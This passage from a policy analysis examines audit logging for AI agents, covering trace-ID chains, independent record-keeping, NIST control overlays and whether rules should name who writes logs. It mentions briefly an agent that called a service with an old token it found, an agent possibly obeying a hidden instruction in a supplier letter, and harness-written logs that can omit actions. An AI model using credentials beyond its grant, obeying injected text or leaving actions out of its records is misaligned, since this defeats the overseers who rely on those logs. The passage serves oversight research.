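act-4   parent del-3   records-agent changes supplier 114's bank account
```

An auditor can follow the parent IDs from the last entry back through the delegation and the approval to the clerk's request. The authorization records also show which permissions were in force at any moment, so the auditor could check whether the approval was still valid when the change occurred.

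The chain depends on every participant passing the identifiers on. The agent at PocketOS called Railway directly with an old token it had found, and that call probably carried no trace ID. Even a complete chain does not prove that the action matched the user's intent. If the agent followed a hidden instruction in the supplier's letter, act-4 could still link correctly to the clerk's request, and the auditor would have to compare the action with the request.

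The draft's sample action record also names the service and the operation, such as creating a calendar event, without giving the details of the event. A record of the bank change in that form would not contain the new account number. Zhao found the same kind of gap in the AIMS audit fields. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names as placeholders and leave the final formats to later specifications, so the missing details could still be added.

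The draft comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a second writer. It treats the agent as untrusted and states that accountability requires an independent auditing service, which signs the records and registers them in an append-only log. This service must be a separate function but need not belong to a separate company. The draft also lets the agent's host process record the agent's actions if it registers the records with such a log, and lets each agent store records in a database run by its own operator.

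Registration protects existing records but can't reveal missing ones. The services' own records could reveal missing ones if another company runs the services. But the same company may own both the accounts payable agent and the payment system, and it could then write every record in the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design doesn't solve collusion among all the parties or a service's refusal to record what happened.

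The overview assigns action records to the agent, but the detailed description places them where the action takes effect, which is where tools and services keep their records. The final specification should assign action records to the service wherever the service can keep a log.

### NIST's overlays for agents

NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of 29 September required US agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The project's page uses "SI agents" to mean ordinary AI agents.

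NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned overlays, which cover single-agent systems, multi-agent systems, assistants based on language models, predictive AI, and developers.

The only drafts on the page are a concept paper from August 2025 that describes all five uses and an annotated outline from January 2026 for predictive AI. Neither agent overlay has a draft there, so the project doesn't yet require any records from an agent's operator.

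NIST's existing catalogue would be a good starting point, although its control AU-9 requires organizations to protect a log, not to keep a second one. NIST says the overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. If it interprets integrity narrowly in the agent overlays, the resulting logs could be well protected but still omit actions.

### General rules or named records

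There are good reasons to keep the rules general. Article 12 has to cover both hiring agents and medical devices, and a list of log fields that suits one would make little sense for the other. A detailed list could also go out of date as agents change. The European Union recently chose flexibility in a related area when it dropped the Commission's power to impose a standard template for providers' monitoring plans, partly so that providers could fit the plans to their own organisations. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

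Cost is a weaker objection, at least for storage. The accounts payable agent takes about 400,000 actions in six months. At the 512 bytes per entry that the Agent Flight Recorder prototype used, a second record of them would take about 205 megabytes. Most of the expense would come from setting up the second recorder and investigating mismatches, which could be a burden for a small company.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because a second log can duplicate personal data. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that even without message contents, a shared trace ID lets services connect a user's activities, and the links between records can reveal the size and structure of a company's workflow to outsiders. They suggest storing hashes instead of contents, encrypting identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them, and replacing the chain of names with an opaque code when a request leaves the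 company.

A general rule, however, lets the company under audit choose its own evidence. None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a log that outsiders could check independently, yet a provider that builds on one of them could plausibly argue that its log meets Article 12. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, also argues for more specific records, but for a different reason. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

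Article 12 lists the records that remote biometric identification systems must keep, so lawmakers can specify records when systems are similar enough. Agents that use business credentials vary more, but they share the weakness that the harness usually writes the log. A rule could address this by specifying who or what must write the log without prescribing its format.

Zhao proposes similar guidance, under which the operator would name a second system, such as an authorization server or a gateway, to record each class of consequential action, and would routinely compare the two records. The second record would hold only the fields needed to check the claim, with limits on access and retention. For the hiring agent, the recruitment system could record the applicant's number, the decision, the time and the account used, without copying the application.

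This rule is better than a long list of mandatory fields because it meets most of the objections about privacy and varied systems and would expose the 20 missing rejections. It would work less well for a small company that rents both the hiring agent and the recruitment system from one vendor, because that vendor could change both logs even though they nominally have different writers.
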